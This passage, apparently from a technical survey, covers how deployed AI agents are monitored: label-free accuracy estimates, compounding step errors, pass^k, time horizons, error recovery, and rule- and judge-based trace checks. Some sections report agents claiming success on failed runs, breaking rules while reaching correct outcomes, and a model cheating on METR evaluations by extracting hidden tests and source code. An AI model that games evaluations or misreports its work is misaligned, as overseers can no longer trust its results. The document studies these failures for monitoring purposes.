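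A change in a fixed-threshold metric is hard to interpret without knowing the share of positive cases. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* tracks a risk score for US veterans at the threshold for the riskiest tenth. True positives fell from 1.8% to 1.4% of patients. If the score flagged a tenth of patients throughout, its precision fell from 18% to 14%, which could mean worse ranking or fewer bad outcomes. The study reports the outcome rate alongside the classification rates for each year, so readers can check whether bad outcomes became less common.

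When labels for recent cases are missing, an operator can sometimes work out the new share of positives from the decisions alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) does this with error rates from an older labelled sample and also computes a confidence interval. For two classes, with π as the share of positives, the idea comes down to one equation:

refusal rate = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

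In the example, the refusal rate drops from 13.5% to 6.7%. With recall 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the equation gives π = (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.02, which is correct. But the equation assumes that the agent's error rates haven't changed. If 10% of requests were still positive and recall had fallen to 0.22, the refusal rate would also be 6.7%. The shop couldn't tell from the refusal rate alone whether a helpful web page had reduced forbidden refund requests or the agent had started approving most of them.

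### Late labels and one-sided labels

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, and in medicine it can last years. Accuracy computed from these labels describes the agent as it was when it made the decisions.

Some labels never arrive, however long the shop waits. In the proportions of the confusion matrix, 10,000 refund decisions include 900 right refusals, 450 wrong refusals, 100 wrong approvals and 8,550 right approvals. Suppose the shop investigates only when a customer complains, and complaints come from 40% of wrongly refused customers, 10% of rightly refused customers and no approved customers. The shop then has labels for 180 wrong refusals and 90 right ones. It computes a precision of 0.33, half the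 true value, and a recall of 1.0, because its labeled data contain no wrong approvals. Measured recall would still be 1.0 if the agent began to approve half of all forbidden refunds.

A random audit avoids this because the shop draws cases from all decisions, whether or not anyone complained, and pays someone to establish the correct answer. The cost limits how many cases it can audit. A weekly audit of 200 cases contains about 20 positives, so the standard error of recall is about seven percentage points. The shop can audit refusals more heavily and correct for the oversampling by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection.

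Without an audit, an operator can still calculate a range for accuracy. If 30% of decisions have labels and 80% of those are right, accuracy over all decisions lies between 24% and 94%, depending on the other 70%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much unrecorded factors distort which cases get labels. In its simulations, about 95% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, but an operator can't confirm the assumption from the data. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds for an agent whose individual decisions nobody has labeled, and tests them on agents that improve the code of NetworkX, an open-source Python package. Bounds reflect the uncertainty from missing labels better than a single figure based on complaints, but wide bounds will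 rarely reveal that an agent has recently got worse.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Several methods estimate accuracy without new labels by using the agent's confidence in its own decisions. Confidence is the score for a refusal and one minus the score for an approval. If the scores are calibrated, 100 decisions at 0.9 confidence contain about ten errors, so the average confidence estimates accuracy.

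Suppose that in a labelled reference month the refund agent had 94% accuracy and an average confidence of 96%. This week its average confidence is 91%.

- Average confidence takes the 91% as the estimate.
- Difference of confidences, which goes back to *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), subtracts the drop in confidence from the old accuracy: 94 − (96 − 91) = 89%.
- Average thresholded confidence looks for the level that 94% of the reference decisions exceeded, say 0.70, and counts how many exceed it now. If 87% do, the estimate is 87%.

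Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends average confidence to the whole confusion matrix. If the agent refuses 100 requests with an average confidence of 0.70, the estimate is 70 true positives and 30 false positives. If it approves 900 with an average confidence of 0.98, the estimate is 882 true negatives and 18 false negatives. Estimated recall is then 70/(70 + 18), or about 0.80. Flühmann and colleagues extend the other two methods similarly.

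Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced the thresholded method and tested it on image and text classifiers. They measured how far each estimate was from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibrating the classifiers on the original data:

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
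|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet photos, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

The last row matters most for monitoring because operators particularly want to hear about new types of request. When the pictures showed subtypes missing from the training data, even the best method was wrong by 11 points on average, which could hide a serious fall in accuracy.

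Flühmann and colleagues compared estimators on chest x-rays from three collections. The accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 points on average for images from the collection that a classifier had trained on, and by about 5 points for images from the other two. CBPE estimated precision and F1 poorly, probably because the classifiers were poorly calibrated. In another test, the researchers added white bars to images so that a classifier learned to rely on them, then changed how often the bars appeared with the disease. The estimates fell, but by less than true performance did. All the methods performed poorly when the share of sick patients changed.

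PAPE, a method by Białek and colleagues, tries to repair the calibration. It trains a second model to tell old requests from new ones, gives more weight to the old labelled requests that resemble the new ones, and recalibrates the scores on this weighted set. Białek and colleagues prove that for accuracy and precision, the error of the estimate can't exceed the calibration error on the new data. If the recalibrated scores are off by 3 points on average, the accuracy estimate is off by at most 3 points. PAPE beat the earlier methods in tests on 959 combinations of census data and classifier, but tables of census answers are far simpler than an agent's trace. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, which develops monitoring software.

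No method performs best in every case. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that plain average confidence often beat more complex estimators on synthetic data, but that the ranking was "heavily case-dependent". *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore averages the calibrated probabilities from several methods, which performed best in most of its tests. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that tracks gradual change step by step and obtains some new labels along the way. This method outperformed several confidence-based methods on school yearbook portraits from different decades.

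These tests used classifiers that make one decision per input. An agent's confidence in its verdict may not reflect uncertainty from an earlier step. The agent that looked up the wrong bottle had a clear delivery date and a clear rule, so it could be 99% confident in approving a refund that the policy forbids.

### When the correct answer changes

All these estimates fail if the correct answer to the same kind of request changes. In the earlier example of a refund window cut to 14 days, suppose 12% of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30. The agent still approves them with the same confidence, so average confidence, its difference from the reference month and the share above the threshold all stay the same, while true accuracy falls by up to 12 points.

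Garg and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, accuracy on the new inputs can be determined only if a further assumption fixes their correct answers. They also show that a method that is right when only the inputs change must be wrong when only the class proportions change, and vice versa, because both changes can produce the same new inputs. PAPE assumes that each input's correct answer stays the same, so its guarantee doesn't cover the shorter refund window.

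Experiments agree with the proof. Solozobov introduced artificial drift into about 590,000 card transactions and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected every case where the inputs changed but missed the cases where only the relationship between the inputs and fraud changed. He adds that CBPE typically overestimates performance during periods of the second kind of drift. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) also found in preliminary tests that CBPE was less accurate under this kind of drift.

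Monitoring sometimes works better with a richer signal than the final score. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor safety classifiers, which block harmful messages to or from a language model. They train small models called probes to read the classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong, with one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. The probe for "safe" verdicts can reveal harmful messages that slip through, which the number of blocked messages can't. In a simulation, the share of messages from an unfamiliar harm category rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 messages. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 of these messages had arrived.

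The method works well on new inputs, but the operator needs access to the classifier's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks. The probes are trained on labelled examples of the current policy, so after a policy change they would also keep applying the old refund window. Sandoval and Topcu also note that changes can go undetected if they don't affect the monitored event rates.

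### The faults these metrics reveal

Classification metrics work well when a fault affects many individual decisions and the labels arrive soon. Suppose an update to the order tool garbles delivery dates, and the agent starts to refuse 30% of the customers who are owed a refund, up from 5%. Accuracy falls from 94.5% to 72%, and the precision of its refusals falls from 0.67 to 0.25. A random audit of 50 cases would be enough to reveal the drop, and many of the refused customers will complain within days.

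Pandey's table of seven failures in live agents rates accuracy and AUC as detecting only two, and those only partially or late. These are early mistakes that spread through later steps, and loss of quality when an overloaded system takes shortcuts. The ratings are his judgement, and cohort reports or audits could improve on some of them. Even these could not show at which step a run went wrong, because the confusion matrix records only the verdict.

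## Success rates when a task has many steps

A refund run ends in one verdict, which an evaluator can put in a confusion matrix, but many agents do longer work with no single decisive verdict. A programming agent, for example, may read thirty files, edit six and run the tests a dozen times before it delivers anything. Evaluators usually mark such a run as a success or a failure and report the share of successes. This success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it can fall sharply when the agent gets only slightly worse at each step.

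### How small error rates compound

Suppose a task has H steps, all of them have to be right, and the agent can't repair a mistake. The probability of success is the probability that step 1 is right, times the probability that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on up to step H. If each of these probabilities equals the same number r, the per-step reliability, then

success = r<sup>H</sup>

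The usual justification for the formula is that steps succeed or fail independently, but a slightly weaker assumption is enough. The risk at each step only has to be the same for every run that has made no mistakes so far, because a run that has made one has already failed.

| Per-step reliability | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
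| 0.99 | 93% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.98 | 87% | 67% | 13% | 0.004% |

If the per-step success rate r falls from 0.99 to 0.98, success on the seven-step refund task drops from 93% to 87%, while success on a 100-step task drops from 37% to 13%. A reviewer who checks 200 single steps would expect two errors before the change and four after it, too small a difference to notice. In 200 complete runs of the 100-step task, the expected number of successes falls from 73 to 27. Success on long tasks is therefore a sensitive indicator of small declines in r, unless the tasks are too long. On 500-step tasks, the agent fails almost every run at either value of r, so the success rate barely changes.

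The success rate on whole tasks can drop because tasks have become longer or because the agent has become worse. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the success rate on 50-step tasks is 61%. It falls to about 37% if the tasks double in length, and to about 36% if the error rate per step doubles. Operators can't tell these causes apart unless they record how many steps each task needs.

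The independence assumption also matters because errors tend to cluster. If an agent makes 100 errors across 100 runs of 100 steps each, its average accuracy per step is 99%. If the errors are scattered at random, about 63 runs contain at least one error and fail. If the errors are concentrated in ten runs, with ten errors each, only those ten runs fail. The success rate is about 37% in the first case and 90% in the second, so an operator can't reliably calculate it from average accuracy per step.

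### One attempt, at least one, or all of them

An agent can succeed on a task on Monday and fail on the same task on Tuesday, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and summarize the results in three ways:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
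- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where each customer needs a correct result the first time. They estimate it by running a task n times and calculating the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If the refund agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so its pass^2 on that task is 54%. Its pass@2 is 96%, because 27 of the pairs contain at least one success.

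Suppose agent A solves the same 80 of 100 tasks on every attempt and never solves the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 80%, so the average success rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | almost 100% | 17% |

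pass@1 hides the difference completely. For A, the shop should find out what the 20 tasks have in common and send them to a person. For B, it could retry failed runs, provided something can recognize a failure. That condition is why pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out the one working attempt. It is misleading for refunds, because eight attempts may mean eight payments. pass^k shows how consistent an agent is, but a low value doesn't distinguish an agent that fails one run in five from one that can't do the task at all.

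Current models resemble both agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested them 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra was closer to agent A, with a pass@1 of 58.3% and a pass^20 of 46.9%. If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%.

These pass^20 figures are probably too high. The paper raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.36 of a success instead of 0. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, which is 8.7%, compared with its reported pass^20 of 11.8%.

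An agent can have a pass^k of zero and still succeed on many of its attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, reports a pass^3 of zero for 11 of 13 agents on one class of decisions and concludes that the failures persist across attempts. But pass^3 is also zero for an agent that solves every task in two runs out of three, so the conclusion requires pass@3 too.

Like average accuracy, pass^k may not change if an update fixes some tasks and breaks as many others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs of the same task before and after the update and applies a statistical test to the pairs.

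### An experiment on the geometric law

Mittal (September 2026) directly tested whether success follows r<sup>H</sup>. The study ran nine models, six open (1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters) and three commercial, on four families of synthetic tasks whose answers a program can check exactly. One family was a tool-use loop in which the model chooses its own actions. Mittal varied the number of steps (five lengths) and how much history the model could see (three settings), and analysed 10,664 trajectories.

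The geometric formula fitted 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family. In the tool-use family, every model's success rate fell from near perfect on two-step tasks, the shortest, to near zero by 16 steps. Mittal ran out of money for model calls before finishing the longest tool-use tasks.

The tool-use result doesn't fit the law well. If success at 16 steps is 5%, a constant per-step success rate r has to be 0.83, which predicts 69% success at two steps, well below the near-perfect result observed. The models must have become less reliable as the run went on. Mittal found that accuracy fell within runs, and advises operators to plan for an increasing risk of failure. A single r can't describe such an agent, even if the law is a fair approximation over a few short lengths. Each tool-use condition appears to have about 15 trials, which gives a standard error of up to 13 percentage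 points. That is too small to explain the fall from near-perfect success to almost none, but it makes the exact shape of the decline uncertain.

Mittal also tested whether the decline comes from the number of steps or the length of the accumulated text. If long text were the cause, showing the model only a limited window of its history should help. Instead, success fell faster with task length. The slope of the log-odds of success against task length was −0.69 with the limited window and −0.44 without it. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters and context length doesn't. It is plausible that steps matter, but a limited window may also remove earlier results that the agent still needs, and this loss could outweigh any benefit from shorter text. A cleaner test would add irrelevant text without adding steps.

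Mittal then projects success rates for tasks of realistic length, getting 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. These numbers don't follow from the stated average r of 0.61, since 0.61<sup>8</sup> is 0.02. The projection may average the success rates of very unequal models and tasks. For example, if 16 of the 36 combinations had an r of 0.994 and the other 20 had 0.31, the average r would be 0.61, and average success would be 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. This split is hypothetical, and nothing confirms that Mittal calculated the projection this way. But if the real split is similar, the 0.24 doesn't describe any actual agent, because at 100 steps 16 combinations would succeed 55% of the time and the rest almost never.

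The models were also old or small by late 2026 standards, and the tasks were artificial. The experiment is good evidence that success rates can collapse within a few steps, but it is a poor guide to how many steps it takes for agents deployed now.

### Tasks measured in human working time

The best-known measurements of long tasks are much more favorable. They come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a logistic curve relating success to the logarithm of human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

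In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. If a 16-hour task takes an agent 200 steps, 50% success corresponds to an r of 0.9965, far above any in Mittal's tool-use loop. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

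A 50% horizon is of little use to a shop that needs refunds to be correct. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) shows how to use it to calculate horizons for higher success rates, assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under this assumption, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of three tasks in a row has about a 51% chance of completing all three (0.8<sup>3</sup>), so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

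Ord later changed his mind, and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk per minute probably falls during a task. He based this on an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted curves of the form exp(−(t/s)<sup>κ</sup>), where t is the task's length and s sets the scale. A κ of 1 means constant risk and a lower κ means falling risk. Hamilton's estimates for the best models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. The difference is small near 50% and large at the reliability that most companies want. This is what the formulas imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

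| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| κ = 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| κ = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

Nobody has measured the last column. It shows why an operator should not calculate a 99% horizon from a 50% one.

The risk may appear to fall only because runs on harder tasks tend to fail early, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half 20%. At the first step the average risk is 10.5%. After 20 steps nearly all surviving runs are on easy tasks, and their average risk is 1.3%, although no task has become safer. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of the kind METR fits cannot rule out that the risk rises within each task.

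Repeated runs of the same task show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, so the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time should be half the ordinary 50% horizon. A shorter length means the risk falls within tasks, and a longer one means it rises. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the length for four successes out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas constant risk would make it four times shorter. Zhao also notes that in 83% of cases all runs of a task by the same model had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

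On METR's older data, Zhao's estimates point to rising risk for all five leading models. On the newer release, the result depends on whether people timed the tasks or METR estimated the times. When METR (2026) moved to the newer tasks, it found that the horizons generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. Even the stronger result may instead arise because an eight-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a four-hour one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points.

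### Human time is a poor count of steps

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each, with two kinds of agent software. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. It was 52% on longer tasks. The decline came mainly from programming. Scores for document processing hardly fell, because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

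The paper says that success falls faster than r<sup>H</sup> predicts, and gives two examples. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. Assuming the third group of tasks needs four times as many steps, the formula predicts 33% there, and the model achieved 22%. But the same calculation for DeepSeek V3 predicts 74%, and it achieved 85%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to errors that persist once an agent is confused. If every step has to be right, this can't be the cause, because a run fails at its first error regardless of how many follow, and clustered errors raise the success rate for a given average accuracy.

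Another of the paper's metrics divides the variance of success on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The strongest models have the highest ratios, which the paper calls a sign of capability. Most of this follows from the success rates themselves, because the variance of a yes-or-no result with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate falls from 93.9% on short tasks to 83.2% on long ones, which alone gives a ratio of 2.4, compared with the 2.6 the paper reports. The ratio therefore adds little for an operator who already has the two success rates.

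Partial credit is more informative than completion rate alone because it shows how far failed runs got. On the longest tasks, the average model completed 53% of runs and scored an average of 0.59 with credit for finished subtasks, so failed runs earned only about 0.13 on average. Most failures were therefore far from complete, which agrees with the conclusion in *The Horizon Gap* that long runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong. The survey calls independent compounding a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law.

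Success rates on real work also depart from the constant-risk law. OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Constant risk would predict about 21% for the longer tasks. The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training but 25% of the time when writing code to run models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so a rising success rate doesn't by itself show that the agents got better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such company data that 80% horizons on real research are far shorter, and growing more slowly, than extrapolations from METR's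 chart imply.

### Agents that recover from errors

The formula r<sup>H</sup> treats every mistake as final. Real agents sometimes notice one. A programming agent that misspells a file name gets an error message and tries again. Let q be the probability that the agent repairs a mistake before it does damage. The effective reliability of a step is then

r′ = r + (1 − r)q

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and repairs none of its mistakes completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. If it repairs half its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its success rate on the task to 37%. If it repairs nine in ten, the rates are 99.8% and 82%. Better repair can therefore help as much as fewer mistakes. A deployed agent can also get worse without making more mistakes if it repairs fewer of them, for example because a tool update replaced a clear error message with an empty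 reply.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If an operator plots success against the number of steps each run used, longer runs will have lower success rates partly because errors made them longer. H in the formula therefore has to be the number of steps the task needs, rather than the number a run used.

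Mistakes also differ in how likely they are to be repaired. Wang and colleagues report that a file-editing agent eventually succeeds in 90.5% of the edits it attempts, counting retries, but after one failed edit the chance of eventual success drops to 57.2%. Retries are therefore more likely to fail after a failed edit, contrary to the assumption of independence.

The same paper examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. In the median run, the first fault came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information. The sample excludes runs in which an agent repaired the fault and succeeded, which weakens this last finding and means the data can't be used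 to estimate q. Another limitation is that a language model, Claude, did the annotation. Still, the unused evidence means that many of these failures were detectable with information the agents already had.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) goes further and argues that agents fail at long tasks mainly because they don't notice their first error and so can't recover from it, rather than because they make errors often. The formula for r′ supports only part of this argument. When q is close to zero, raising q and lowering the error rate are both effective, and which takes less effort depends on the task. The argument is stronger when a later step is irreversible, such as a refund payment, because the agent has to notice its error before that step.

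### Right result, forbidden or lucky route

So far, a run has counted as a success if its result was right. But an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule or by luck. For example, the refund agent might fetch the customer's latest order without asking which bottle leaks, and happen to get the right one.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers Yao and colleagues' customer-service benchmark suitable for reliability tests partly because its agents must follow explicit rules about refunds and fees. But the benchmark's check of the final database misses some violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rescored successful runs, requiring compliance with the rules and the customer's wishes at every point. About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed this stricter test, as did 76% of a Mistral model's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. The stricter score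 also changed the ranking of the models.

Newer models also reach the required outcomes while breaking rules. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921. They lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or wrote something without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, with some runs counted more than once. The group without evidence includes the runs that succeeded by luck, since its most common fault was acting before obtaining the evidence. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of them, so only about 52% of its runs were fully correct.

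The share of successes that were tainted grew with difficulty, from 11% in the easiest setting to 45% in the hardest. Outcome scores therefore overstate reliability most on hard tasks, and correct work declines faster than the success rate. If a shop's requests get harder, the agent may maintain its success rate by taking more shortcuts.

How much a violation matters depends on the rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also looked for violations in runs with a perfect outcome score. One common type was a message that contained both text for the customer and a tool call, which the system's instructions forbid. This type accounted for 449 of 723 instances in Claude's traces and often made no difference to the result. A refund without the customer's consent is more serious, so an operator who counts both types together will learn little about harm.

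Cheating also affects METR's time horizons. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and in another it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the cheating.

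Repeating a task doesn't expose a flawed method that happens to give the right result every time. Suppose a test customer has ordered two bottles on separate occasions and wants a refund for the one that leaks. If the newer bottle leaks, an agent that always refunds the latest order will pass all eight runs and get a perfect pass^8. A second test in which the older bottle leaks would expose the flaw in a single run.

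## Checking the steps of a run with rules and judge models

If an agent refunds the latest order without asking which bottle leaks, it makes a mistake in the middle of the run that may not affect the success rate. An operator can find this mistake in a single trace by writing rules that a program applies to each step, or by having a judge model read the trace.

### Rules that a program can apply

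The simplest rules check tool arguments. A program can check that the order number exists and that the refund does not exceed the price the customer paid. The second check would stop a refund of $5,404 on a $54.04 bottle.

Other rules check the order of actions. For example, the refund call must come after the identity check and the customer's confirmation. Such rules should specify only the order the task requires, because an agent can read the policy before or after the purchase record and still be right. Rules stricter than the task reject correct runs. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 web agent runs and found that common rule-based checks under-report success. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a data analysis run that failed a check because the agent rounded average prices to cents, while the expected file kept every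 decimal place.

A program can also compare the agent's claims with the tool output. If the closing message promises a refund of $54.04, the trace must contain an accepted refund call for $54.04. Agents often claim work they have not done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with a message claiming success. Such messages ended nearly half of the failed runs in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result, though one such domain is not enough to show that the checks made the difference. Comparing claims with tool calls would not catch all 616 failures. Advani identified them by the wording of the last message, so they can include runs in which the agent did what it claimed, but to the wrong order.

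The final database state is the strongest evidence of whether a run succeeded. Live requests have no expected state to compare it with, but rules can check conditions that hold in any correct database. For example, the total refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid.

### A refund based on a stale record

Suppose the shop's phone staff refunded the leaking bottle this morning. The customer hasn't seen the money yet and asks again in the chat. The order tool returns last night's copy of the record, which shows no refund. Every decision the agent makes follows from that record. It verifies the customer, finds the order inside the 30-day window, gets confirmation and refunds $54.04 a second time.

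| Check | What the program compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Amount against the price in the order record | Pass |
| Order of actions | Identity check and customer's yes before the refund call | Pass |
| Claim | "$54.04 refunded" against the refund tool's reply | Pass |
| Age of the record | Date of the order record against the time of the call | Fail, if the tool supplies the date |
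| Database | Total refunds for the order against the amount paid | Fail: $108.08 against $54.04 |

The database check works only if the program reads the payment system directly, because a program that read the stale copy would also miss this morning's refund. The age check needs a time limit, and a short limit will flag many old copies that are still correct.

Of these checks, only the age limit would catch a wrong refusal. If a stale record shows "in transit" for a parcel that has arrived, the agent refuses the refund and the database doesn't change. The trace does contain a clue, because a customer whose bottle leaks must have received it. A program that detects this in free text is hard to write, but a judge model might detect it.

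### What a judge model receives and returns

Pisupati and colleagues tested judges on retail tasks from Yao and colleagues' benchmark and on data analysis tasks. For each step, the judge receives the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the step itself, but nothing that happened later. Its rubric describes four types of error: wrong information given to the customer, faulty reasoning, a wrong tool call, and a failure to ask a question or look something up. The judge writes out its reasoning and a short critique, then names one or more of these error types or answers "none".

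A judge using this rubric could easily miss both mistakes caused by the stale record. The rubric defines wrong information as information that conflicts with the tool outputs or the agent's instructions, and the agent's messages conflict with neither. To catch the wrong refusal, the shop could add a criterion such as "Does anything the customer wrote contradict a tool result that the decision depends on?" No criterion would catch the double refund, because the trace contains no sign of the earlier payment, so the judge would need more evidence. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that handle images, gives its judge the completion criteria and a list of database changes.

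Three data scientists reviewed 1,131 of the errors that the judges in *Counsel* flagged. They agreed well on a sample that all three labelled, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.78 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-OSS-120B, set to high reasoning effort, flagged 430 errors. It pointed to a real error in 84% of cases and explained it correctly in 58%. Qwen3 flagged 248 and was slightly more precise, at 87% and 60%. But it located only 216 real errors in the same traces, against 362 for GPT-OSS-120B, so it missed many that GPT-OSS-120B found. The reviewers looked only at flagged steps, so the number of errors that both judges missed is unknown.

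An operator then has to combine the verdicts on single steps into one verdict on the run. If a single flag is enough to mark a run as bad, longer runs are more likely to be marked bad by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, each independently, will flag 13% of perfect seven-step runs and 87% of perfect 100-step runs. The shop could reduce these false alarms by counting only flags on steps that change something, such as refund calls, or by requiring a second judge to confirm each flag, but either method will also miss more real errors.

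### How much judges agree

Two judges who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random at its usual rates. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

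*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) uses a judge model to identify what the researchers call state drift, in which an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the current one is available to it. (In the double refund, by contrast, the current record never reached the agent.) DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions about long conversations, with all the necessary facts in the prompt, and got 36 wrong. The judge model then worked through a fixed series of questions about each failure, asking whether the right fact was in the prompt, whether the answer was correct but badly formatted, and whether the model used the current value but reasoned badly. Only failures with no other explanation counted as state drift.

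Fan and colleagues gave the same rubric to a DeepSeek-V4 judge and to GPT-4o, which comes from a different model family. Their reported rates imply these counts:

| | GPT-4o: state drift | GPT-4o: something else |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: state drift | 16 | 7 |
| DeepSeek: something else | 4 | 9 |

The judges agree on 25 of 36 cases, so the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, is 0.694. DeepSeek chose state drift 64% of the time and GPT-4o 56%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 × 0.56 + 0.36 × 0.44, or about 0.52. That gives a κ of 0.37.

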